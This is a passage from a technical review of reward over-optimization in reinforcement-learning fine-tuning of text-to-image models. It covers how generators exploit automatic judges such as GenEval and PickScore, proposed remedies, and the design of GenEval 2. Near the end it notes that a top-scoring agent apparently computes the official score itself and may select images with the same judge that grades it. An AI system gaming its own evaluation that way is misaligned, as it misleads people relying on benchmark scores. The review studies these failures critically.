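Comparing one generator before and after a change is safer, because much of the judge's error should be the same both times. This holds only if the change doesn't affect how easily the detector recognizes objects, and training on the detector's reward may do that. Scores also vary by chance. Li and colleagues estimated that with one picture per prompt, random variation moves a 100-point faithfulness score by about 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2-klein. Two versions would then typically differ by 1.8 or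 3.4 points, respectively, by chance alone, which is as large as many published gains. Averaging over four pictures per prompt roughly halves this difference.

Even the averaging method can change a GenEval score. Zhang and Liu scored the same pictures from the untuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at 0.64 when they averaged over prompts and 0.65 when they averaged over the six tasks.

The top GenEval scores also have little room left to rise. *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) lists Flow-GRPO at 0.967, so a further gain of three points would nearly reach a perfect score. Checking whether such a gain is real would take little work. Three points correspond to about 66 of the 2,212 pictures in a full run, and annotators could look at the pictures whose GenEval result changed.

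## 2025–2026: changing the training to limit over-optimization

Human audits reveal over-optimization only after it has happened. Flow-GRPO's KL penalty can prevent some of the damage, but its strength must suit the generator and the reward. Liu and colleagues' penalized run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium still reached an OCR score of 0.92, whereas a penalized run on Stable Diffusion 3 in *The Image as Its Own Reward* reached only 0.80. Several groups have therefore looked for other remedies. Some change what the judge rewards or how training compares pictures, while others update the judge along with the generator or limit how strongly each picture can change the generator.

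### Changing the reward

Malformed objects had appeared under every reward that Hong and colleagues tried, so they built an extra judge, ArtifactReward, that looks only for such defects. It is an open vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with its weights unchanged. Only the question it answers is new. The first version was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?", and a program improved it in rounds:

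1. The model answers the current question for a set of about 200 clean and defective pictures.
2. A language model looks at some of the wrong answers, works out what the question failed to cover and writes new versions.
3. The program keeps the versions that give the correct answers the highest probability.

The final question mentions lighting, object placement and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. The reward is

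P("no") / (P("yes") + P("no"))

On the 202 pairs of clean and defective pictures, ArtifactReward was right 80% of the time, with ties counted as half, compared with 68% for ImageReward, the best existing judge. The 80% figure is optimistic if any of those pictures were also used to tune the question.

Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to their earlier training runs. GPT-4o graded the results on the WISE benchmark:

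| Janus-Pro size and first reward | Realism, first reward alone | Realism, with ArtifactReward | Consistency, first reward alone | Consistency, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, Grounding DINO | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1 billion, HPS | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 billion, Grounding DINO | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 7 billion, HPS | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The larger model's realism score fell from 0.55 under both rewards, and adding ArtifactReward raised it above that original level. Consistency with the prompt changed little, so the extra judge mainly improves the pictures' appearance. The evidence comes from another vision-language model, which could miss the same defects as Qwen.

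Other groups replace one overall score with a list of written criteria, or rubrics. RubricRL writes a separate checklist for each prompt during training, according to Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*. Their own method learns a single list for all prompts from just 256 pairs of pictures with known human preferences. Gemini 3 Flash explains why people might have preferred one picture and turns the explanation into general criteria. Qwen3-VL-8B then checks every picture against every criterion, and the score is

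Σ wⱼ × P("yes" | picture, prompt, criterion j)

A regression fits the weights wⱼ to predict people's choices, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Gemini writes more criteria for the pairs that the list still predicts incorrectly, and the process repeats.

Kao and colleagues used the rubric list as a reward to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with Flow-GRPO. On the short prompts of TIIF, a test of instruction following, the score rose from 65.3 to 71.6, compared with 68.8 after training on the preference score HPSv3. On the short prompts of UniGenBench++, another benchmark, training on HPSv3 lowered the score from 61.0 to 58.8, while training on the rubrics raised it to 62.7. In one example, the prompt described a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator trained on HPSv3 added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score.

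The written criteria make such a failure easier to diagnose, but they don't make the judge very accurate. With the learned list, Qwen3-VL-8B matched human judgments on 62.5% of pairs from unfamiliar data, compared with 59.4% for HPSv3 and 50% for guessing. Gemini 3 Flash reached about 71% with the same kind of list, but a larger model takes more compute at every training step.

According to *NormGuard* (Pan, Pang and colleagues, 2026), RewardDance has that drawback but reduces reward hacking by scaling up the reward model. Gao and colleagues' results for language models suggest that a larger reward model should help, since the downturn was weaker with larger proxies.

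Mixing several existing rewards is cheaper, but one of them can dominate. *The Image as Its Own Reward* reports a run on OCR and PickScore together that reached 0.91 on text but only 21.60 on PickScore, slightly below the untuned generator's 21.70. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, see a deeper problem in the usual loss,

C − Σ wₖ × Rₖ(picture)

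where Rₖ is the score from judge k and C is a target shared by all prompts. They argue that some prompts can't reach this target honestly, so training pushes them into exploits. As written, however, C is a constant and has no effect on the gradient. What the loss lacks is a point at which to stop.

One remedy trains the generator toward scores it has already achieved for the same prompt. The generator draws many pictures for each prompt, and the program keeps the Pareto front, which is the set of score combinations that no other picture beats by being at least as good on every score and better on one. Training then moves the scores of weaker pictures toward that front. A GPT-4o-based program also checks for early signs of collapse, removes the judge responsible and restores an earlier version of the generator. The remaining judges are more reliable, so the front can advance during training.

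Ba and colleagues also count how often a picture beats the baseline on every score. With their method, 48% of pictures do so when there are two scores, but only 17% do when there are four. An average can hide losses on some scores because a large gain on another can offset them.

### Ranking pictures within a group

*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces reward hacking to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. When the scores in a group are nearly equal, their standard deviation is tiny, so dividing by it turns trivial differences into large advantages, which Wang and colleagues call illusory.

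Suppose a judge scores four pictures of the apples and the cup. In one case the scores are far apart, and in the other they are almost equal:

| Picture | Scores far apart | Scores close together | Advantage in both cases | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.706 | +1.67 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.701 | −0.19 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.700 | −0.56 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
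| D | 0.20 | 0.699 | −0.93 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

Training reinforces picture A equally whether it outscores picture B by 0.5 or by 0.005. The smaller lead could easily come from a slightly darker background.

Pref-GRPO uses a judge that compares two pictures at a time. Each picture's reward is its win rate, the share of the other pictures in its group that it beats. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates spread out between 0 and 1, which avoids the tiny standard deviation. But GRPO normalizes win rates too, so four nearly identical pictures still get advantages as large as ±1.34. The change mainly prevents one picture with an unusual score from dominating its group. It does not protect against a judge that always prefers darker pictures, because those pictures win their comparisons.

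An experiment with FLUX.1-dev separates the effect of ranking from that of the new judge. In the second row, UnifiedReward scores served directly as rewards, while in the third the program used the same scores to rank the pictures. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the results on UniGenBench, the paper's own benchmark.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 1.27 |
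| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 1.38 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 1.39 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 70.5 | 1.44 |

On UniGenBench, Pref-GRPO scored 5.8 points higher than ordinary training. Replacing the scores with win rates computed from them accounts for 0.7 points, and the other 5.1 came with the pairwise judge. The win rates may have helped more with appearance. Training directly on UnifiedReward scores made the pictures unnaturally dark, and the samples suggest that using win rates from the same scores greatly reduced the darkening.

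Wang and colleagues also reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, which lowered the UniGenBench score only to 67.9. A consistent preference for some irrelevant feature would be a harder test than random mistakes.

People checked the benchmark's grader, but not the trained generator. Gemini agreed with the majority of five annotators on 83% of 400 individual checks.

### Updating the judge during training

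If the reward model stays fixed, the generator can keep learning to exploit its weaknesses for as long as training continues. *The Image as Its Own Reward* introduces Adv-GRPO, which changes the reward model whenever the generator seems to be exploiting it. The method uses a preference score in the role that the discriminator plays in a GAN.

The stronger generator Qwen-Image first draws eight reference pictures for each prompt. During training, PickScore rates these references along with pictures from the generator in training, Stable Diffusion 3. If the generator's average is higher than the references' average, the program takes this as a sign of reward hacking. It then adjusts the last two layers of PickScore's image network to minimize

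−log R(reference) − log(1 − R(generated))

where R is the judge's score. This raises the scores of the references and lowers those of the generated pictures, so a style that had been earning too much reward becomes less profitable.

Adv-GRPO reached a PickScore of 22.78, almost the same as Flow-GRPO's 22.82, but human evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's pictures for quality 70% of the time. The comparison is somewhat uneven because only Adv-GRPO had access to pictures from Qwen-Image. Some of its advantage may come from imitating a better generator rather than from closing loopholes in PickScore. The updated judge can also learn any difference between the two generators' pictures, whether or not people care about it.

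The method doesn't update rule-based judges such as GenEval or an OCR program. For these, the reward is

λ × rule-based score + (1 − λ) × CLIP similarity to a reference picture

The OCR program still scores large, upright letters higher, but a picture filled with lettering is less similar to the reference. The model trained with references and Flow-GRPO both reached an OCR accuracy of 0.91, and people found the first model's pictures more attractive 85.3% of the time.

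A third version drops the task score. It trains a small classifier on top of DINOv2, a general image model, to distinguish reference pictures from generated ones, and uses the classifier's output as the reward. This raised Stable Diffusion 3's GenEval score from 0.61 to 0.69. Training on GenEval produces a larger gain, but this one is better evidence that the pictures match their prompts because GenEval's detector wasn't used in training.

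### Repairing the limit on each update

In *GRPO-Guard*, Wang and colleagues keep the reward and repair the clipping. For a picture with a positive advantage, clipping should stop the reinforcement once a step's probability ratio ρ exceeds 1 + ε. In a flow model,

log ρ = −‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δ) − (Δμ · z) / (σ√Δ)

where Δμ is the change in the predicted average, z is the random noise drawn at that step, σ is its strength and Δ is the step size. The second term averages zero, but the first is never positive. The ratio therefore tends to stay below 1 and seldom reaches the upper limit. In a Flow-GRPO run, clipping never stopped a positive update. Training could keep reinforcing whatever the judge overrated.

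GRPO-Guard adds the first term back and removes the factors that differ between steps:

corrected log ρ = −Δμ · z

GRPO-Guard also reweights the denoising steps. In Flow-GRPO, the size of the gradient varies about twentyfold between noisy and nearly finished images, and GRPO-Guard reduces this to about 2.5-fold.

The table compares runs of equal length, all without a KL penalty. The held-out score is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward on a separate set of prompts, scaled so that the untuned generator scores 1.

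| Generator and reward | Reward score, standard method | Reward score, GRPO-Guard | Held-out scores, standard method | Held-out scores, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, OCR | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev, OCR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

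GRPO-Guard did better than the standard methods, Flow-GRPO for Stable Diffusion and DanceGRPO for FLUX.1-dev, in every comparison at nearly the same reward. But at a GenEval score of 0.95, Stable Diffusion's held-out scores with GRPO-Guard were still 11% below the original model's. The GRPO-Guard runs also used lower learning rates, which could explain some of the improvement, though the method rescales gradients, so the rates are hard to compare.

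An ordinary KL penalty may protect this generator better than GRPO-Guard does. In Liu and colleagues' penalized run, which also reached 0.95, ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03, whereas with GRPO-Guard it fell from 1.06 to 0.87. The two studies used different prompts, so their results aren't directly comparable, but GRPO-Guard's main advantage may be speed. The GRPO-Guard paper acknowledges that better clipping can't remove errors in the judge.

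### Training on pictures drawn in advance

GDRO, the method that Wang and colleagues compared with Flow-GRPO on FLUX.1-dev, doesn't generate new pictures during training. The original model draws 16 pictures for each prompt beforehand, and the judge scores them once. Training then uses groups of six. For each picture, GDRO computes

s = β × (original model's error − tuned model's error)

The error measures how badly a model predicts the velocity after the program adds noise to the picture. A high s means tuning has made the picture more probable.

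The rewards set a target share for each picture:

share = exp(r / τ) / Σ exp(r / τ)

with τ = 0.05. GDRO computes shares from the s values in the same way and trains the generator to bring them closer to the targets. It then leaves out the top picture and repeats the comparison for the rest of the group. An additional term keeps the best picture from becoming less probable, which had hurt image quality in early tests.

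Unlike GRPO, this calculation doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. With the close scores from the earlier example, picture A's target share is 27%, just above the 25% of an equal split. When the scores are far apart, its share is almost 100%. Small errors in the judge's scores therefore have little effect, while clear differences still have a large effect.

At a GenEval score of 0.85, the methods compare as follows. The coherence and style scores come from UnifiedReward, and Wang and colleagues' corrected score combines GenEval and quality.

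| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | Coherence | Style | Corrected score | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.62 | 3.62 | 3.24 | 0.465 | |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.85 | 3.53 | 3.11 | 0.476 | 250 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.85 | 3.54 | 3.12 | 0.483 | 295 |
| GDRO | 0.85 | 3.57 | 3.16 | 0.515 | 68 |

GDRO lost about half as much coherence as Flow-GRPO and about 60% as much style. The corrected score subtracts 3 from the average quality score, which makes GDRO's lead look larger. Simply multiplying GenEval by the average quality score would still put GDRO first, but by only about 1%. The training hours exclude the time needed to generate 16 images for each of 50,000 prompts, although developers can reuse those images in later runs.

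GDRO's corrected score also stops rising eventually, so the method delays over-optimization but does not prevent it. Because it trains only on images the original model generated, it may do little for prompts that model never gets right. The setting β, which controls how close the tuned model stays to the original, must be tuned as carefully as a KL penalty. A value of 6 worked best for GenEval but led to collapse on text, where 12 was better.

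### Penalizing only part of the change

A KL penalty discourages every departure from the original generator, including useful ones. GARDO instead combines an incentive for variety with what Pan and colleagues describe as gated, adaptive regularization. In their own work, Pan and colleagues focus on the length of the predicted velocities. With three training methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they found that these velocities had become 5% to 15% longer than the original model's.

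A longer velocity moves the picture further from its starting noise. If every velocity grows by a small fraction δ, the average squared size of the result grows by about 2δ. In the finished picture this tends to show up as harsh contrast, sharp edges and unnatural color. NormGuard therefore adds the penalty

λ × max(0, (‖v_tuned‖² − ‖v_original‖²) / ‖v_original‖²)

The penalty is 0.21λ for a velocity 10% longer than the original and zero for one of equal or shorter length, whatever its direction. Shortening the velocities after training didn't work, because the network had already adapted to the longer ones.

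Pan and colleagues tested NormGuard in seven combinations of generator, training method and reward. In all seven, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4.1 chose its pictures more often than those from ordinary training. For one training method on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Qwen3.5 chose NormGuard's pictures 64% to 35%, while PickScore was nearly the same (0.866 against 0.869).

On FLUX.2-klein, NormGuard's penalty did more than postpone the decline in realism, at least between rounds 160 and 200. Ordinary training raised PickScore from 0.898 to 0.905 over those rounds, while a realism detector's score fell from 0.259 to 0.240. With NormGuard, PickScore was 0.910 and realism 0.274 at round 200, so stopping ordinary training at round 160 would not have matched it on either measure.

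These tests used PickScore and HPSv2 as rewards, which are not faithfulness scores. NormGuard would probably be less effective against GenEval exploits such as leaving wide gaps between objects, because a generator can rearrange a scene without making its velocity vectors longer. Pan and colleagues leave Flow-GRPO for later work because its loss has a different structure.

### Which improvements people confirmed

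The evidence for ArtifactReward, Pref-GRPO and NormGuard comes from automatic judges. The other methods below also have human comparisons:

| Method and reward | Who judged | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-GRPO, PickScore | 12 experts, 100 prompts | Flow-GRPO at nearly equal PickScore | Preferred for quality, 70.0% |
| Adv-GRPO, OCR | 12 experts, 100 prompts | Flow-GRPO at equal OCR accuracy | Preferred for beauty, 85.3% |
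| Adv-GRPO, DINOv2 | 12 experts, 100 prompts | Untuned generator | Preferred for beauty, 72.4% |
| *AutoRubric-T2I* | 30 people, 20 prompts | Untuned generator and two other rewards | Chosen as best, 44.8% |
| GDRO, OCR | 21 people, 20 prompts | Untuned generator and two Flow-GRPO versions | Chosen for quality, 33.8%; untuned, 33.1% |
| GRPO-Guard, GenEval and OCR | People comparing 100 pairs | Standard training | Preferred for quality |

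Ba and colleagues also report a human win rate of nearly 80%.

The Adv-GRPO study is the largest, with 12,000 judgments. Its comparisons at equal reward are especially useful because they rule out less training as the reason for Adv-GRPO's advantage. But the Flow-GRPO runs it was compared with apparently had no KL penalty, and Liu and colleagues had already shown that such runs can badly damage the pictures. The untuned generator is harder to beat. With the OCR reward, people preferred Adv-GRPO to the untuned generator for prompt match 77.6% of the time, but it lost slightly on beauty. With PickScore, it lost on quality. Only the DINOv2 version improved beauty, quality and prompt match together.

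Kao and colleagues report 44.8%, where chance would give 25%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. That margin is about what 600 independent votes would give, but all 600 votes concern the same 20 prompts, so the result for new prompts is less certain than the margin suggests.

There is little human evidence on the effects of training on GenEval's reward. GRPO-Guard's raters compared two trained generators, and that comparison can show that one is less damaged than the other, but not that either follows prompts better than the original generator. GDRO's raters saw only pictures from the text task.

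The automatic scores can't fill this gap, because HPSv2 and UnifiedReward both often failed to pick out the clean picture in Hong and colleagues' pairs. These two judges make up two thirds of GRPO-Guard's held-out average, and GDRO's corrected score relies on UnifiedReward alone to measure quality.

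## 2025–2026: designing compositional benchmarks to withstand optimization

Better training methods can limit the damage to a generator, but they don't make a benchmark informative again once developers have trained on it. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues published their audit of GenEval and released a replacement, GenEval 2. They wanted prompts that were hard for current generators but easy for the judge to check, and a judge that would drift more slowly. They didn't test what happens when someone trains a generator to score well on GenEval 2, but by autumn 2026 other groups had run experiments that partly answer that question.

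### Three to ten atoms per prompt

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from three to ten atoms. A program fills templates with words chosen at random from a fixed list of 40 objects (half of them from COCO), 18 colors, patterns and materials, six positions, three actions and the numbers two to seven. For example, "three red mushrooms to the left of a blue suitcase" could be a prompt with six atoms. The only restriction on combinations is that only animals can chase, play with or jump over each other. Many of the scenes are odd, so it is harder for a generator to succeed by drawing what usually goes together.

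People checked 400 images from each generator atom by atom. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of prompts entirely right.

Most of that difference arises because a prompt succeeds only if all its atoms are right. If each atom independently had an 85.3% chance of being right, a three-atom prompt would succeed 62% of the time and a ten-atom prompt 20%, and the average over all lengths would be 38%. The actual average is only slightly lower. The individual atoms aren't especially hard either. On the original prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 99% of objects and 91% of attributes right, though only about 70% of counts and positions.

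The benchmark therefore has less room for improvement than one would expect from a score of 35.8%. By the same calculation, raising the share of atoms a generator gets right by ten points, to 95%, would roughly double the share of prompts it completes, to 72%.

### Two ways to average the answers

The judge is an open vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the score is Soft-TIFA. TIFA relies on a language model to write its questions, which can miss part of a long prompt. Soft-TIFA doesn't need one, because the program that wrote the prompt has a record of every atom and can fill in a question for each. The judge's probability for the right answer then replaces TIFA's count of right and wrong answers. With N questions and probabilities p₁ to p_N, the two versions of the score are

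arithmetic mean (AM) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

geometric mean (GM) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Suppose the prompt is "three red mushrooms", and the judge scores "mushrooms" at 0.95, "red" at 0.95 and "three" at 0.2. The arithmetic mean (AM) is 0.70, which estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean (GM) is 0.57, because a single low score reduces it more. When the judge assigns an atom a probability near zero, the GM falls almost to zero. In an example from Kamath and colleagues, the judge gave two of seven atoms probabilities below one in a million, and the image had an AM of 0.71 and a GM of 0.01.

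The released list has 6,012 questions for the 5,200 atoms in the 800 prompts, because the judge also has to count objects that the prompt introduces only with "a". A second blue suitcase would lower the score, whereas GenEval would not penalize it.

The GM separates correct images from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA with the same underlying model. Most of its lead over VQAScore comes from images generated from rewritten prompts (94.4% against 90.5%). The two metrics score nearly the same on images generated from the original prompts (94.2% and 93.5%).

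The size of the score is less reliable. The table compares human ratings with Soft-TIFA on the original prompts.

| Generator | Atoms right, people | AM | Whole prompts right, people | GM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| BAGEL | 71.7 | 70.9 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |

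The AM is within 2 points of the human figure for all five, but the GM is 6 to 14 points too high. One reason is that the GM isn't the probability that a whole prompt is right. In the mushroom example, that probability would be the product of the three answers' probabilities, 0.18, if the answers were independent. The GM takes the cube root of this product, which makes short and long prompts comparable but also gives a doubtful picture more than half a point even when a person would mark it wrong.

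The error also varies between generators. Gemini leads Qwen-Image by 10.8 points on the GM but by only 4.2 in human ratings. With 400 pictures per generator, even the lead in human ratings could be due to chance.

### Learning from a critic's corrections

The two most informative tests of whether GenEval 2 withstands optimization come from methods that don't use its score as a reward. In *UniEvo-VL*, the generator draws a picture, and a vision-language model, the critic, lists the errors and writes a revised prompt. If the user asked for two red cups and got three, the revised prompt stresses that there must be exactly two. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the generator, receives the revised prompt, while the generator in training receives only the original. Training brings the generator's denoising predictions closer to the teacher's, so that it learns to make the correction without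 the revised prompt. In the stricter version, the generator first redraws the picture from the revised prompt, and the example is used for training only if the critic accepts the result.

With Qwen-Image-2512, a later version of Qwen-Image, this raised the GM from 31.9 to 35.1. The critic and GenEval 2's judge are both versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, so the generator might have been learning to produce images that this particular model scores highly. An experiment without the redrawing step gives some evidence against this. The GM fell from 32.9 to 32.4 with the Qwen critic but rose from 33.0 to 35.5 with an outside critic, GPT-5.6-Luna.

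The newer Qwen-Image-2.1 improved far more, from 13.3 to 40.4 on average over three runs. Much of that gain may have little to do with correcting mistakes. In a control experiment, the teacher received ordinary rewrites from Qwen's own prompt enhancer, which never sees an image. The GM still rose from 13.5 to 32.4, about 73% of the gain from feedback in the matching run. Qwen-Image-2.1 probably does badly on short prompts and learned in both cases to treat them like long ones.

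The other method is Hindsight Twins, from Li and colleagues, whose critic had placed four brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset. Their method keeps the critic's scene but cancels it out. The critic writes its revision with a gap, and the program fills the gap once with what the user wanted ("four brown monkeys") and once with what the picture showed ("three brown monkeys"). The generator's training target is

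v(user's prompt) + λ × 2σ × [v(revision with "four") − v(revision with "three")]

where v is the teacher's predicted velocity, σ is the noise level and λ sets the strength of the correction. Both revisions mention the log and the sunset, so these largely drop out of the difference and mainly the number remains. The factor 2σ gives more weight to the early, noisy steps, which settle the layout.

### Practicing on the template

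GenEval 2's word list and template are public, so anyone can produce new prompts of the same kind. For two objects in a given position, each object can have seven counts (including "a") and 19 attributes (including none). This gives

(7 × 19 × 40) × (7 × 19 × 39) × 6 ≈ 166 million prompts

A developer can draw thousands of such prompts without repeating one of the official 800. But the same list yields only 240 number-object pairs and 720 attribute-object pairs. The official prompts mention each object about 50 times on average, so another set of the same size trains a generator on every word in the test.

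Li and colleagues measured how much this practice raises scores. They rebuilt the template program, generated 800 prompts with no exact match in the benchmark, and trained Qwen-Image-2512 on them with Hindsight Twins. Its GM on the official prompts rose from 31.8 to 49.0. When they trained on the official prompts instead, it reached 48.8. One slow run lowered the second average, which could hide a small benefit from training on the official prompts, but a rival method also scored almost the same either way (44.4 and 44.5).

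A search for copied prompts would therefore have found nothing and revealed little about how well training had prepared the generator for the test. *UniEvo-VL* filtered its 50,000 training prompts more strictly, also removing reworded versions of test scenes, such as "a cat to the right of a dog" for "a dog to the left of a cat". (Li and colleagues describe *UniEvo-VL* as training on the 800 test prompts, but *UniEvo-VL* itself reports holding them out.) Even this filter leaves other scenes of the same kind in the training set.

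Training of this kind is legitimate and can teach a real skill, but how far that skill extends is an open question. After Li and colleagues trained on half of GenEval 2's prompts, the GM on the other half rose by 11 points. Scores rose from 73.9 to 77.3 on the older GenEval and from 82.9 to 84.1 on OneIG-Bench, whose prompts describe fuller scenes. These two tests left less room for improvement, so the gains aren't directly comparable, but people who write ordinary prompts will probably see a benefit closer to the smaller gains.

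### A second judge and unrequested habits

Li and colleagues also used InternVL3.5-38B, a model from another family, to answer the same GenEval 2 questions about the same pictures. They trained the generator in the first row below on the 800 new prompts. They trained the other two generators on half of the official prompts and tested them on the rest.

| Generator | GM, official judge | GM, second judge |
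|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 31.8 → 49.0 (+17.2) | 48.8 → 62.8 (+14.0) |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 19.6 → 30.7 (+11.1) | 35.4 → 47.9 (+12.5) |
| FLUX.2-klein | 23.5 → 25.4 (+1.9) | 40.9 → 43.9 (+3.0) |

Qwen-Image-2512's gain was about four fifths as large under the second judge as under the official one, and the other two generators gained more under the second judge. These results give little sign that the generators had learned quirks of Qwen3-VL. However, no people rated the pictures, and having a second judge answer the same questions can't reveal faults in the questions. The two judges' scores also differ by 15 to 17 points on the untrained generators, so only the gains are worth comparing.

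Neither judge measures what the questions leave out. In their sunset experiment and a similar one with a vintage-film look, Li and colleagues also used InternVL to check whether the images had the look that the critic had added to every revision. For comparison, they used a rival method, the cross-author pair, which subtracts the user's wording, error included ("three brown monkeys"), from the critic's full revision. The added look therefore doesn't cancel out.

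| Generator and added look | Training method | GM | Pictures with the look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2512, sunset | Cross-author pair | 31.8 → 37.6 | 1.4% → 98.6% |
| Qwen-Image-2512, sunset | Hindsight Twins | 31.8 → 49.3 | 1.4% → 1.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein, vintage film | Cross-author pair | 23.5 → 28.5 | 3.8% → 94.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein, vintage film | Hindsight Twins | 23.5 → 24.4 | 3.8% → 2.7% |

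A leaderboard based on GenEval 2 would show the first row as an improvement of almost 6 points, although nearly every picture now has a sunset that was not in the prompt. In the FLUX.2-klein test, it would also rank the generator with the faded film look above the one without it.

Training with Hindsight Twins also seems to favor plain backgrounds. With the ordinary critic, their share in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's pictures rose from 62% to 76%, and to 83% after more training. Li and colleagues present this as keeping backgrounds clean, but plain scenes also make objects easier for a judge to recognize, and generators trained on detector rewards moved toward them too. *UniEvo-VL* likewise reports muted colors and many plain, light backgrounds, and suggests that the wording of its feedback prompts may be the cause.

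### A short test of direct optimization

In a baseline closer to what Flow-GRPO did with GenEval, Li and colleagues trained Qwen-Image-2512 by reinforcement learning with DiffusionNFT, rewarding each picture for the share of GenEval 2's questions it satisfied. With one picture for each of the 800 new prompts, the GM fell from 31.8 to 27.4. With four pictures for each official prompt, it rose to 37.8, and the second judge's score rose from 48.8 to 53.5.

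This doesn't show that GenEval 2 resists direct optimization. The training lasted only four rounds of 60 updates, and the reward came from the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, not the smaller judge's probabilities. A developer with more computing power could train for thousands of steps on the exact score, or follow its gradient, since the judge's weights are public.

With the geometric mean (GM), such training would gain most from improving the weakest atom. In the mushroom example, raising the doubtful "three" from 0.2 to 0.4 lifts the GM from 0.57 to 0.71, while raising both of the other atoms from 0.95 to 0.99 lifts it only to 0.58. Focusing on the weakest atom is useful if the picture is wrong there, but harmful if the judge has scored a correct picture too low. Kamath and colleagues found that Soft-TIFA gave actions such as chasing an average of 31.4, while people accepted 65.0% of them. Training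 could therefore concentrate on pictures that people already accept, and might replace natural poses with whatever pose the judge recognizes. Only 86 of the 6,012 questions concern actions, so the overall effect would be small, but the same problem would arise with any other atom that the judge underrates.

### GenEval 2 scores in late 2026

The highest scores come from systems that generate or edit several images for each prompt. *Look Back to Move Forward* (2026) describes an agent that plans up to five generation or editing steps, can return to an earlier image, and submits one final image.

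| System | Pictures and edits per prompt | GM, official judge | GM, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 1 | 44.6 | |
| *UniEvo-VL*, Qwen-Image-2.1 | 1 | 40.4 | |
| *UniEvo-VL*, with one correction | Up to 2 | 50.3 | |
| Hindsight Twins, new prompts | 1 | 49.0 | 62.8 |
| Hindsight Twins, official prompts, 12 rounds | 1 | 54.7 | 67.1 |
| Hindsight Twins, official prompts, with one correction | Up to 2 | 59.4 | 69.6 |
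| EPIC | Up to 32 | 71.5 | |
| *Look Back to Move Forward* | Up to 5 | 84.3 | |

The best official score in the table rose from 44.6 to 84.3 in ten months, which leaves much less room for improvement. The table isn't a ranking of methods, because these systems have different generators and different access to the test.

The 84.3 score also needs checking by another judge. The agent's software computes the GM while it runs, and its average is within a millionth of a point of the official scorer's, so it is in effect running the official judge. If the agent uses the judge's answers to decide what to edit or which picture to submit, it is selecting with the same judge that grades it, as *SANA 1.5* nearly did with GenEval. In that case, people would probably see a smaller improvement than the gain in score.

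### Other defenses and their costs

| Defense | What it makes harder | What still gets through | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder or more detailed prompts | Saturation | Training on similar prompts | A judge that can check them |
| New prompts for every test | Memorizing the prompts | Learned errors of the judge | Scores from different dates are hard to compare |
| Hidden prompts | Copying the test | Practice on a public template | Outsiders can't inspect the prompts |
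| Hidden judge | Training on the judge itself | Errors that many judges share | Outsiders can't reproduce the scores |
| Pairwise comparisons | Reaching a ceiling | Styles that the judge prefers | Many comparisons, and ranks that depend on the competitors |
| Quality and variety scores | Empty or repetitive pictures | Faults that no score covers | More judges to validate |
| Scheduled human audits | False gains and drift | Overfitting between audits | Money and time |

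More detailed prompts don't keep a benchmark hard for long. UniGenBench's leaderboard for long English prompts lists a score of 95.41, apparently the overall score, for an entry from December 2025. *GenOlympiad* (2026) goes beyond adding detail, with tasks such as counterfactual instructions, symbolic systems and physical consistency. The best image model tested, Nano Banana Pro, gets 23.9 under strict scoring and 40.0 under relaxed scoring.

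A benchmark this difficult can distinguish between generators that other tests can't. Nano Banana 2 gets a strict score of 12.4 on *GenOlympiad*, about half of Nano Banana Pro's. In a broader comparison in *LLaDA-Image* (2026), a report on an open image generator, the two score nearly the same, with Nano Banana 2 at 59.8 and Pro at 59.5.

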